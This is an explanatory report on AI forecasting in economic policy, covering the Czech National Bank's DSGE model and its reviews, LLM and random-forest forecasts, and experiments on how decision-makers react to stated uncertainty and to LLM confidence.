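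GPT-5 seems to mix data with judgement, much as human forecasters do. In the explanations that Zhao and colleagues collected, 62 percent of the citations were to official statistical sources. The model described adjusting or judging its own figure in 47 percent of the explanations, but showed a calculation in only 9 percent.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also a poor way to measure its uncertainty. In the week before the March 2026 inflation figure, the middle half of Qwen3-80B's hourly nowcasts spanned just 0.05 percentage points. It had the steadiest estimates of the four agents and the largest final error, 0.6 points. Ranges that a model states explicitly may be more reliable. The newer models in Vivalt's study gave fairly well-calibrated ranges for the effects of policies, but their ranges for next year's inflation may not be as good.

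Live evidence on year-ahead forecasts is especially scarce and soon becomes outdated. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model when Alam and colleagues set up their test in April 2024, but their paper didn't appear until early 2026. Neither live test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which may well forecast better. A year-ahead test of a model released today would take a year to produce its first result and a decade to produce ten that don't overlap. A finance ministry that wants to use a current LLM for next year's budget will therefore have to judge it mostly by its short-term forecasts and the records of older models.

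## AI forecasting in use at central banks

Central banks set interest rates several times a year, so they cannot wait the decade it would take to test year-ahead forecasts well in live use. Several banks already use machine learning or LLMs alongside their older models. The Czech National Bank (CNB) is unusually well documented. Its board rejected the advice of its own DSGE model, outside economists then reviewed the model, and the bank has since published tests of several AI methods.

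### Seven percent or eleven

Aleš Michl became governor of the Czech National Bank in July 2022, when inflation was 17.5 percent and the bank's main interest rate was 7 percent. Inflation peaked at 18 percent two months later. In *Governor’s Lecture at MIT*, Michl (2026) recounts that the bank's DSGE model implied the rate should rise to 8, 9, 10 percent or even higher. In *Branching paths*, Hinge (2025) puts the peak of the model's rate path at 11 percent. The board kept the rate at 7 percent until late 2023, and inflation reached the 2 percent target in February 2024. Michl concluded that "the previous generation of DSGE models failed" and that the bank must add machine learning to its tools.

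The board thought that most of the inflation came from imported energy and goods, and higher Czech interest rates could not make European energy cheaper. Czech companies had also started to borrow in euros at lower rates, which weakened the effect of raising rates on koruna loans. The model left this out. The board therefore relied on a strong koruna to make imports cheaper.

The board preferred one causal theory to another rather than replacing theory with trend. It could not have determined whether 7 percent was enough by extrapolating past inflation.

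John Muellbauer, an Oxford economist who later reviewed the model, thinks it implied such high rates because it misjudged how households respond to inflation. If the interest rate stays at 7 percent while expected inflation rises from 5 to 8 percent, the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) falls from 2 to −1 percent. In the model, households respond by spending now instead of saving, which pushes prices up further, and the bank has to raise rates sharply to stop the increase. Muellbauer argues that most real households would probably cut spending, because inflation reduces the value of their savings and their wages lag behind prices. A much smaller rise in rates would then be enough.

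### Did the outcome prove the model wrong?

The fall in inflation shows only what happened with an interest rate of 7 percent. The model's advice concerned the effect of setting a higher rate instead, and nobody observed the Czech economy at 11 percent.

A made-up example shows how little the outcome settles. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 5 percent in early 2024 if the interest rate *R* stays at 7 percent, and each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by 0.75 points. Let *m* be the effect of any unexpected change in import prices:

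$$\pi = 5 - 0.75\,(R - 7) + m$$

If import prices bring no surprise, the bank needs a rate of 11 percent to bring inflation down to 2 percent. Then import prices fall, and *m* turns out to be −3. Inflation reaches 2 percent with the rate still at 7 percent, and a rate of 11 percent would have pushed it to −1 percent. The advice was bad because the model's forecast of import prices was wrong, even though its estimate of the effect of interest rates was exactly right.

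Falling import prices probably contributed to the fall in Czech inflation. Michl calls the fall in global prices of commodities and goods "crucial" and cites a study by staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In that study, global factors account for 85 percent of the fluctuations in Czech inflation. That figure is an average for 2000 to 2023, so it does not measure how much imports contributed to this particular fall, but it makes a large contribution plausible. The government's budget, weak demand and the central bank's campaign for wage restraint may have mattered too.

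The exchange rate provides better evidence against the model's equations. According to Michl, the model implied that the koruna would strengthen only if the bank kept raising rates. The bank stopped, and by spring 2023 the koruna was stronger against the euro than it had ever been. Muellbauer had criticised this part of the model, which assumes that expected movements in exchange rates cancel out differences in interest rates between countries. Even this evidence is inconclusive, because other news could also have moved the currency.

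Michl was judging his own board's decision, but Aron and Muellbauer (2025) agree with him about the 11 percent, writing in *Summary of the external review of the CNB's modelling framework* that the board "wisely rejected" it. Separately, they note that the model's October 2021 forecast for inflation a year ahead missed by one of the largest margins in Europe.

### The bank's backtest of two LLMs

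The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* compares the bank's forecasting record with those of two LLMs. For each quarter from early 2019, staff told OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead as if they had no later information. The table gives the root mean square errors (RMSEs) in percentage points, grouped by the period being forecast. "Core model" is the bank's DSGE model.

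| Period of outcome | OpenAI o1 | Core model | Grok 2 | Market analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 quarters | 5.28 | 5.48 | 6.19 | 6.63 |
| Stable inflation, 5 quarters to early 2021 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| High inflation, 8 quarters to early 2023 | 7.94 | 8.41 | 9.05 | 9.99 |
| Return to target, 6 quarters to autumn 2024 | 1.81 | 0.50 | 3.45 | 2.31 |

OpenAI o1 has the smallest overall error only because of the eight quarters of high inflation. RMSE squares the errors, so those quarters account for 95 percent of o1's total squared error and 99 percent of the core model's. The core model was more accurate than o1 in both of the other periods, and its error was less than a third of o1's as inflation returned to target. It also beat the market analysts in all three periods, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DSGE models simply failed.

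Nobody forecast the surge well. Forecasts that were typically off by 8 points would have been useless to the board, whichever method produced them. The bank also reports that from 2021 to 2023 its model had larger errors than the models used at the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Swedish and Norwegian central banks. Czech inflation was higher than in most of Europe and so probably harder to predict, so comparing relative errors would have been fairer.

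The LLMs may have known the outcomes, since the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore later information. A small leak would be enough to produce o1's lead. If o1's forecasts in the high-inflation period would have been no better than the core model's without later information, giving the true outcome a weight of just under 6 percent would cut the error from 8.41 to 7.94. The bank notes that o1 pointed to persistent inflation for most of 2021, when analysts expected a quick return to target. That could reflect good judgement or training data that covered 2022.

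The comparison has no naive benchmark either. Annual averages give a rough idea of how simple rules would have done. Inflation was 10.7 percent in 2023 and 2.4 percent in 2024, so a rule that repeated the previous year's rate would have missed 2024 by 8.3 points, and a rule that always forecast 2 percent would have missed 2023 by 8.7. The core model's error of 0.50 points over roughly this period looks very good by comparison, though six quarters is a small sample.

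Those accurate forecasts date from mid-2022 to autumn 2023, which includes the months when the model implied much higher interest rates. A DSGE forecast includes its own path for interest rates. If the inflation forecasts assumed the higher path, inflation fell about as far as predicted without the extra rate increases. The model may have overstated how much those increases would lower inflation, or cheaper imports may have lowered it instead.

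Nobody can ask this question about the LLMs, because the bank's staff do not know what interest rates or exchange rates o1 and Grok 2 assumed. The staff also warn that the answers contain a random element, which makes them hard to reproduce. They describe the LLMs as independent of any economic theory, but that is doubtful, given how often LLMs pick the same answers as a panel of leading economists.

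### What the outside reviewers advised

In January 2024 the board commissioned three reviews of its models, the first in the bank's history. The reviewers agreed that the bank should rely less on a single model, but disagreed about which model should come first.

Roman Šustek of Queen Mary University of London recommended keeping the DSGE model, g3+, and adding more small models alongside it. Some would be purely statistical, so that staff could argue about why these models' forecasts differed from those of g3+. Muellbauer wanted to scrap g3+ for a semi-structural model, which takes some of its equations from theory and fits the rest more freely to data. Karel Brůna and Martin Mandel of the Prague University of Economics and Business proposed running both models for a time. They expected the bank to choose a main model eventually, because two full forecasts would be expensive and confuse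 the public.

Much of the dispute is about what a model can leave out. The equations of a DSGE model have to be solved together, which keeps the model small. One such model, g3+, had no banks or asset prices. Brůna and Mandel think a semi-structural model could include the financial sector in more detail and with much less effort. But economists can keep adding to such a model until it fits the past. Šustek notes that editors of academic journals distrust this practice. Their suspicion is reasonable, because estimating extra coefficients can make forecasts less accurate.

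Muellbauer also suggested an agent-based model, which simulates many separate households and firms and how they affect one another. Such a model can include a broken supply chain or a limit on how much people may borrow against a house, so economists could use it to answer questions about the effects of policy that they could not answer with g3+. The Bank of Canada already uses an agent-based model for monetary policy.

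Few central banks had relied on a DSGE model as heavily as the Czech National Bank (CNB). In a 2024 survey of 34 central banks reported by Hinge, 62 percent produced their main forecast with a semi-structural model and only one bank (3 percent) used a DSGE model. The CNB's *Central banks’ macroeconomic forecasts* describes another survey, in which every central bank combined structural models, data-driven methods and expert judgement. These surveys are evidence of what practitioners find workable, but not of which model forecasts best.

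The Czech National Bank's response has been more cautious than its governor's verdict. According to the bank's *Less theory, more reality*, staff are developing two semi-structural models. One stays close to theory and is meant to explain how policy works, while the other uses more data for short-term forecasts. Both will run in the background before the board decides whether to use them. Meanwhile, the bank planned to keep producing its baseline forecast with g3+ "for the foreseeable future", and Brázdík, Musil and colleagues (2025) upgraded that model. In *Monetary policy analysis at the crossroads* (2025), Jan Frait, a deputy governor, says he never favoured DSGE as the only approach.

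### Bernanke at the Bank of England

The Bank of England had missed the same inflation surge. Its governors asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported serious weaknesses in the Bank's software and in its main model, which was also a DSGE model. He recommended rebuilding the modelling system and publishing alternative scenarios, so that the public could see how interest rates might respond if the economy developed differently.

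Much of Bernanke's review of forecasting at the Bank of England concerned the upkeep of its models. One recommendation, quoted by the Economics Observatory, was that model maintenance "should be an ongoing priority", with much more staff time. The economists writing there had earlier challenged the Bank to test its model on the 1970s, another period of war, expensive energy and high inflation, and the Bank had replied that the period was not relevant. After reading the review, they wondered whether the Bank had simply lacked the capacity to run the test.

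Like the CNB, the Bank of England has since started to build a semi-structural model. It is too early to say whether the change will improve its forecasts, and other countries' experience offers limited guidance. Central Banking's *Economics benchmarks* finds that most of the features Bernanke proposed for the main model are used by only a handful of central banks.

### Economists and a random forest on the same day

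The CNB's best evidence for machine learning comes from a smaller task, estimating GDP growth in the current quarter. Since 2023, its economists and a random forest have each made this estimate using the same data on the same day. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports the results from a lecture by Michl. The economists, who combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, had an average error of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the random forest, which had no human help.

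A random forest consists of many decision trees. To build one tree, a computer takes a random sample of past quarters and splits them by the question that best separates strong growth from weak growth, such as whether electricity use rose by more than 1 percent. It then splits each group again, perhaps by truck traffic, and continues until the groups are small. At each split it considers only a random selection of the indicators. To make a forecast, the computer finds the group that the current quarter belongs to and averages the growth of the past quarters in it. If growth in those quarters was 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent, the tree's forecast is 0.6 percent.

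The CNB averages 1,000 such trees. A single tree is unreliable because a few odd quarters can change its splits, but the trees' mistakes partly cancel out. If each tree's error averages zero and has variance *σ²*, and the errors of any two trees have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average error of *B* trees is

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

In a random forest of 1,000 trees, the part of the forecast variance that shrinks as trees are added is already close to zero, so another thousand trees would hardly help. The remaining variance depends on how correlated the trees' forecasts are. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 30 percent of the variance of a single tree, and a correlation of 0.8 leaves 80 percent. The random samples are meant to lower this correlation.

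The gap of 0.01 points in this live test is too small to be meaningful. The test covers at most 15 quarters, and if the difference between the two errors typically varied by 0.1 points from quarter to quarter, its average would have a standard error of about 0.026. The two figures also do not show how much either side improved on a naive rule. The economists may have seen the forest's estimate before settling on their own, because the bank was adding machine learning to its nowcasting at the time. Still, an automatic method that matches a team of specialists is useful if it frees them for other work.

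Michl expects the random forest to outperform the economists soon. Even if it does, the board will not be able to use it to decide what to do about interest rates. The model has learned which indicators move with output, which is enough for a nowcast but not for predicting the effects of a policy. For example, truck traffic helps it estimate growth because trucks carry goods that companies have produced. If the government paid hauliers to drive empty trucks around the country, the model's growth estimate would rise, but GDP would not rise to match.

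A nowcast covers a quarter that has already begun, but a change in interest rates takes many months to affect prices. The board therefore needs to know where inflation is heading over the next year or two, and how much a different interest rate would change it.

### A forest for inflation

In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (2026), Blaha, Botka, Michl and a fourth colleague forecast inflation over a longer horizon, three to twelve months ahead. They used 72 indicators, including German prices, exchange rates and household expectations, and first trained the forest on data from 2002 to 2010. They then moved forward a month at a time, forecasting and retraining as they went.

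Blaha and colleagues used a quantile regression forest. An ordinary random forest gives one number, but this kind keeps the whole spread of past outcomes in the matching groups, so it can give a range of forecasts, including the level that inflation should stay below 95 percent of the time. To get a single forecast, they took a weighted average of five points in the range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Every month they reset the weights to whatever would have worked best over the previous year, with recent months counting for more.

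Suppose the five points for a month's price rise are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The usual forecast is the middle one, 0.2. If the forest's recent forecasts have been too low, the method shifts weight to the higher points, within limits. Weights of 0, 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent give a forecast of about 0.35 percent. Commercial forecasters did a simpler version of this in the 1970s, when they adjusted a model by its recent errors.

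The table shows errors in forecasting the price change in a single month, relative to those of a random walk. The linear model averages about 500 small regressions.

| Months ahead | Autoregression | Linear model | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The forest is the most accurate method at three horizons and about as accurate as the linear model at twelve months. Its advantage over the other methods is modest, and statistically significant at the 5 percent level only at six months. As with quarterly output growth, the random walk is a weak benchmark here.

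The forest also missed the surge that had discredited the DSGE model. From 2021 to 2023, inflation rose above the 95th percentile of its six-month-ahead forecasts. This follows from how a forest works. Each forecast is an average of past outcomes *πᵢ*, with weights *wᵢ* that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\hat\pi = \sum_i w_i \pi_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \min_i \pi_i \le \hat\pi \le \max_i \pi_i$$

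A forest can never forecast a monthly price rise larger than any in its training data. Blaha and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect the forest to forecast high inflation better in future because its training data now include some. However, they base this on an analysis of data already used to train the forest. It could still fail to forecast a surge with different causes.

A linear equation or a DSGE model can forecast values outside the range of past data. The core model still had an error of 8.41 points in the high-inflation quarters, so this ability did not help much.

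Michl says the new method is not a black box, because it shows where the risks to inflation come from. Blaha and colleagues divided each forecast among groups of indicators using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. An indicator's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when that indicator is added, taken over the possible orders of adding the indicators. If foreign prices get a large share, the forest's forecast depended heavily on them.

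Michl goes further and says the results help the bank see "what we can influence and what we cannot". That does not follow, and the paper he co-wrote describes them as "descriptive rather than causal". Suppose the forest relies on household expectations because people notice price rises early. Talking expectations down would then change the forecast but not inflation. The paper is also less critical of structural models than the lecture is, and says their internal consistency remains valuable for policy.

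### Other uses

Some of the least controversial uses of AI are in measurement. The CNB collects prices from online shops and has to sort the products into the official price index's categories, which is difficult when a shop lists baby food under "For children". Staff used an AI model to turn each product name into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for names with similar meanings, and assigned each product to the nearest category. For thousands of Tesco products, the results matched the shop's own sections 99.7 percent of the time for the broadest categories and 80.1 percent for the narrowest. Someone still has to check which is right when the two differ.

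LLMs can also turn text into data for an ordinary equation. SUERF's *GDP nowcasting power of PMI news releases using ChatGPT* describes a study in which ChatGPT scored news releases about monthly business surveys according to how strong they made the economy sound. The researchers then estimated

$$\text{GDP growth} = \beta \times \text{text score} + \text{existing nowcast}$$

If *β* is not zero, the text contains information that the existing nowcast missed. The scores significantly improved nowcasts based on ECB staff projections, and improved on the official first estimate of GDP. When a model scores old news releases, its training data may already include how the economy turned out, so this result also needs to be tested on new releases as they are published.

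Economists at the Swedish central bank tested random forests and neural networks and said the methods were ready for wider use as a complement to existing models, according to Central Banking's *AI forecasting outperforms traditional methods*. The BIS has built a general-purpose forecasting model that other institutions can download and apply to their own data. *BISTRO* reports that the model performs well against traditional methods and predicted how persistent and widespread the 2021 inflation surge would be.

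The BIS model also makes conditional forecasts, in which the user fixes the future path of one variable and the model predicts the others. A policymaker could easily mistake these for estimates of a policy's effects. If a user enters a high interest rate, a model trained on past patterns will predict the inflation that has usually accompanied high rates. Central banks usually raise rates when inflation is a problem, so the model may well predict more inflation. The policymaker needs to know the effect of setting the rate, an intervention Pearl writes as do(*r*).

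One way around this is to leave the causal calculation to a model built for it. A Federal Reserve note from October 2026 pairs LLMs with semi-structural models. In such a pairing, an LLM can help turn a plainly worded question into a scenario, and the equations calculate the effect of a different interest rate. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the equations, but economists can inspect and dispute them. The BIS's MaRCo, from November 2026, is a research assistant, and a tool of that kind affects advice earlier, through the evidence that economists find and read.

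### Who answers for the advice

The CNB's seven board members vote on interest rates and remain responsible for their decisions, whatever the source of the advice. In his lecture on the GDP test, Michl said, "The judge remains human." That means little unless the board members can disagree with the AI and explain why.

In 2022 the board could challenge the assumptions behind the advice by pointing to companies borrowing in euros, and Muellbauer could later trace the high rates to an assumption about how households respond to real interest rates. If the same advice had come from o1, the bank would not have known which assumptions to challenge. It could have asked for an explanation, but an LLM's explanation can differ from what drove its forecast.

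People and older models can be opaque too. Aron and Muellbauer found that most of the board was unhappy with how staff used g3+. Members complained of group thinking, of unclear assumptions and "expert judgments", and of too little room to explore other scenarios. An LLM might improve on that process by producing alternative scenarios for the board to question, provided that someone checked them.

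Checking forecasts takes skilled staff. Šustek calculated that researchers made up only 0.67 percent of the Czech National Bank's employees, compared with 1 to 3.1 percent at seven other central banks, and warned of "institutional groupthink". The bank has since merged its research teams into one department. A central bank that used automatic forecasts mainly to save on economists could lose the people most likely to notice when the forecasts stopped working.

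It would be sensible to divide responsibility between staff and the board according to what each controls. Staff can answer for choosing a method that suits the question, for the method's past errors, and for recording the model version, instructions and data. The board can answer for how much weight it gave the forecast. Without the staff's record, nobody could later tell whether a bad decision came from the forecast or from the board's use of it.

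The model version matters because suppliers often replace their LLMs and, as the CNB's staff point out, different generations may reason differently. If a bank chose o1 for its results in the 2025 backtest and then let its supplier replace o1 with a newer model, the bank would be taking advice from a model it had not tested.

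## Experiments on telling decision-makers how reliable a forecast is

A central bank's board needs to know how reliable a forecast is to decide how much weight to give it. An adviser can tell the board how far the outcome might be from the forecast and how accurate the same method has been. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether giving decision-makers this information improves their decisions or just encourages them to stop listening.

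### The argument over admitting uncertainty

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for precise predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One of his main examples is how the CBO gives Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the budget. In March 2010, the CBO estimated that the health-care reform then before Congress would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range.

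Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and that an analyst usually needs strong assumptions to get a single number. He recommends calculating the answer under each credible set of assumptions and reporting the range. For example, the CBO's range of multipliers implies that $10 billion of extra demand could add between $3.8 billion and $19 billion to output in a year. A legislator who saw only the central figure of $11.5 billion would not know that the effect could plausibly be a third as large.

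This approach suits questions about a policy's effects, because an adviser rarely has a record of past errors on the same policy. For a baseline forecast, the adviser can usually base the range on past errors.

Officials may not want a range. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist who offered one that "ranges are for cattle". More seriously, people who dislike a policy may use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the evidence. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Similarly, a minister who would rather not prepare for higher unemployment could cite a wide range as a reason to do nothing.

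But false precision can also give a minister an excuse to ignore advice. If a confident forecast fails, the minister has a reason to dismiss the next one, and if two confident advisers disagree, the minister can pick the more convenient answer. Both arguments depend on how people react, and experiments can test at least some of those claims.

### Ranges, hedges and public trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested the common belief that admitting uncertainty destroys trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives their average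 ratings on seven-point scales.

| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal hedge | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain but did not significantly reduce trust. The verbal hedge reduced trust in both the number and the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hedges lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

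They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9 percent made readers see it as less certain, but did not measurably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In the earlier experiments, calling a number "estimated" did not affect how uncertain people thought it was.

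The comparison slightly favoured the range, which contained more information than the hedge, so it is good evidence against vague hedges but weaker evidence against a clear explanation in words. Readers also struggled to judge the size of a range. In one experiment, halving or doubling its width did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to them. An adviser should therefore give people something to compare the range with, such as the usual error of a naive benchmark.

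These experiments concerned present facts, and people may react differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths was given as a range rather than a single number. People also interpret ranges differently. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies found that 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

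More precise forecasts seem to influence people more. In *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) presented professional inflation forecasts of varying apparent precision to households in the United States and Germany. Households were more likely to revise their own expectations after seeing a precise forecast, but those who revised did not adjust by much more. This is roughly what a candid adviser would want, since people should pay less attention to a less certain forecast.

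### What happens after a forecast misses

Decision-makers may stop listening to an adviser who reports past errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 people chose between a human's forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first study, participants predicted how well business students would do and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine the bonus, some watched the model forecast 15 students' results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

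The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. Its forecasts for the business students missed by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for participants. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, the human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had seen both sets of forecasts, although the model had been more accurate for 83 percent of them. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing human errors did not consistently reduce confidence in humans.

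These results are a reason to take care in presenting a track record. Participants saw the model's misses one at a time, and nobody told them that forecasting students' success is hard. Showing the model's average error beside that of a simple alternative might avoid some of the reaction, though Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this. Hiding the record would not help for long, because statistical agencies publish the outcomes.

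Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A board may therefore be more willing to use an AI forecast that it can adjust, but staff should keep the original to check whether the adjustments help.

Other experiments found that people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the *weight on advice*:

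$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a minister expects inflation of 4.0 percent, hears a forecast of 3.0 percent and settles on 3.7 percent, the minister has moved 30 percent of the way to the forecast, giving it a weight of 0.3. In one experiment, participants guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, and all received the same advice of 163 pounds. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88 percent of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

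The two sets of results are compatible because participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts also tended to prefer the model or were indifferent. An AI adviser may therefore start with more trust than a human one and lose it faster. *Do People Like Algorithms?* found in surveys that a brief account of an algorithm's data changed many people's choices, but at least a third clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information did not change their preference.

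Experts may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. The evidence that experts discount advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them less accurate, because the accuracy comparison rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them.

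### How officials respond to evidence

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 people, run at development banks' workshops and headquarters and by video. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Participants estimated how likely a programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and estimated again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

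They compared the changes with *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. If a person expects an effect of *μ* with variance *v²*, and a study finds *Y* with variance *s²*, the new estimate should be

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + k\,(Y - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study's standard error is 0.5, *k* is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 3.6. If the standard error is 2, *k* is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 2.4. An official who ignores the standard error might estimate 3.0 in both cases, which gives too little weight to the more precise study and too much to the less precise one.

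Vivalt and Coville found that participants responded too little to the width of confidence intervals and updated more on good news than on bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, and to give 95 percent ranges that are 31 percent too narrow. The biases did not differ significantly between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, but policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

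If officials mostly overlook intervals, printing one beside a forecast may produce less of either the benefit Manski hopes for or the harm the critics fear. In a follow-up, however, people responded more appropriately when shown a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. For a forecast, the closest counterpart to sample size is the number of past forecasts behind the track record.

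Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also found that politicians pay attention to sample size. They offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. The officials valued larger studies more and changed their beliefs more after reading them, but about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials reacted more to good news than to bad news.

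In a second experiment, they invited a random subset of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the probability that a municipality was using the letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised the probability by about 4 points.

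Evidence can therefore change what governments do, at least when the policy is cheap and simple. But the session presented positive findings about an effective policy, so we can't tell whether mayors would have ignored the research if the presenter had stressed its uncertainty. A direct recommendation with no evidence might also have worked. To test whether officials use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore a finding, researchers could give some officials the finding with a range and others the same finding without one, then compare how often each group acts on it.

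### When an LLM states its confidence

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which an AI model's apparent confidence affected how much people relied on it, and in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved trust and accuracy. Warren, Eser and colleagues found only small effects in a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong. Depending on the version, the answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, a confidence of 85 or 30 percent, icons for its sources, hedged or confident wording, or nothing extra.

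People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence, which is a very small difference if the signal is reliable. Participants also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

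A low-confidence signal may soften that disappointment slightly. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Some of the difference may reflect lower initial expectations.

Interviews with eight users suggest one reason the signals had so little effect. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its work. An adviser should therefore say what its percentage refers to, for example "an 80 percent chance that inflation will be between these two figures".

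### Whether the stated confidence is accurate

A clear range is harmful if it is far too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 LLMs 1,000 questions with numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search news articles published before September 2025 and had to give ranges that would contain the answer 90 percent of the time. None reached 90 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3 percent and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5 percent.

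Gemini's 90 percent ranges contained only 79.1 percent of outcomes. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, those ranges extended 1.26 standard deviations either side of the forecast when they should have extended 1.64, so they needed to be about 31 percent wider. The results were better for small numbers, which include most inflation rates. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80 percent of the time. Newer models also generally did better than their predecessors, so current models may be closer to 90 percent.

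Simply making every range wider is not a solution, because a range of −50 to 50 percent would nearly always contain inflation and be useless. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore used a version of the *interval score*, which also penalises width. For an 80 percent range from *l* to *u*, the score is

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + 10 \times (\text{distance of the outcome outside the range})$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose one adviser says that inflation will be between 1.1 and 4.9 percent, and another says between 2.5 and 3.5. If inflation is 3.2 percent, the first adviser scores 3.8 and the second scores 1.0, so the narrower range does better. If inflation is 5.5 percent, the first scores 9.8 and the second 21.0, so the wider range does better. Over many forecasts, advisers get the best average score by giving the range they believe.

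Models are also overconfident in other tasks. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. The ranges the models gave with 99 percent confidence contained the answer only 65 percent of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were overconfident mainly about events to which they gave high probabilities, and that they forecast economics less well than politics. But most of the newer models in Vivalt's study gave fairly accurate ranges for the effects of policies.

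Language models may sound certain partly because of how they are trained. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a suggestion that models learn to sound certain because the people who rate their answers prefer certainty.

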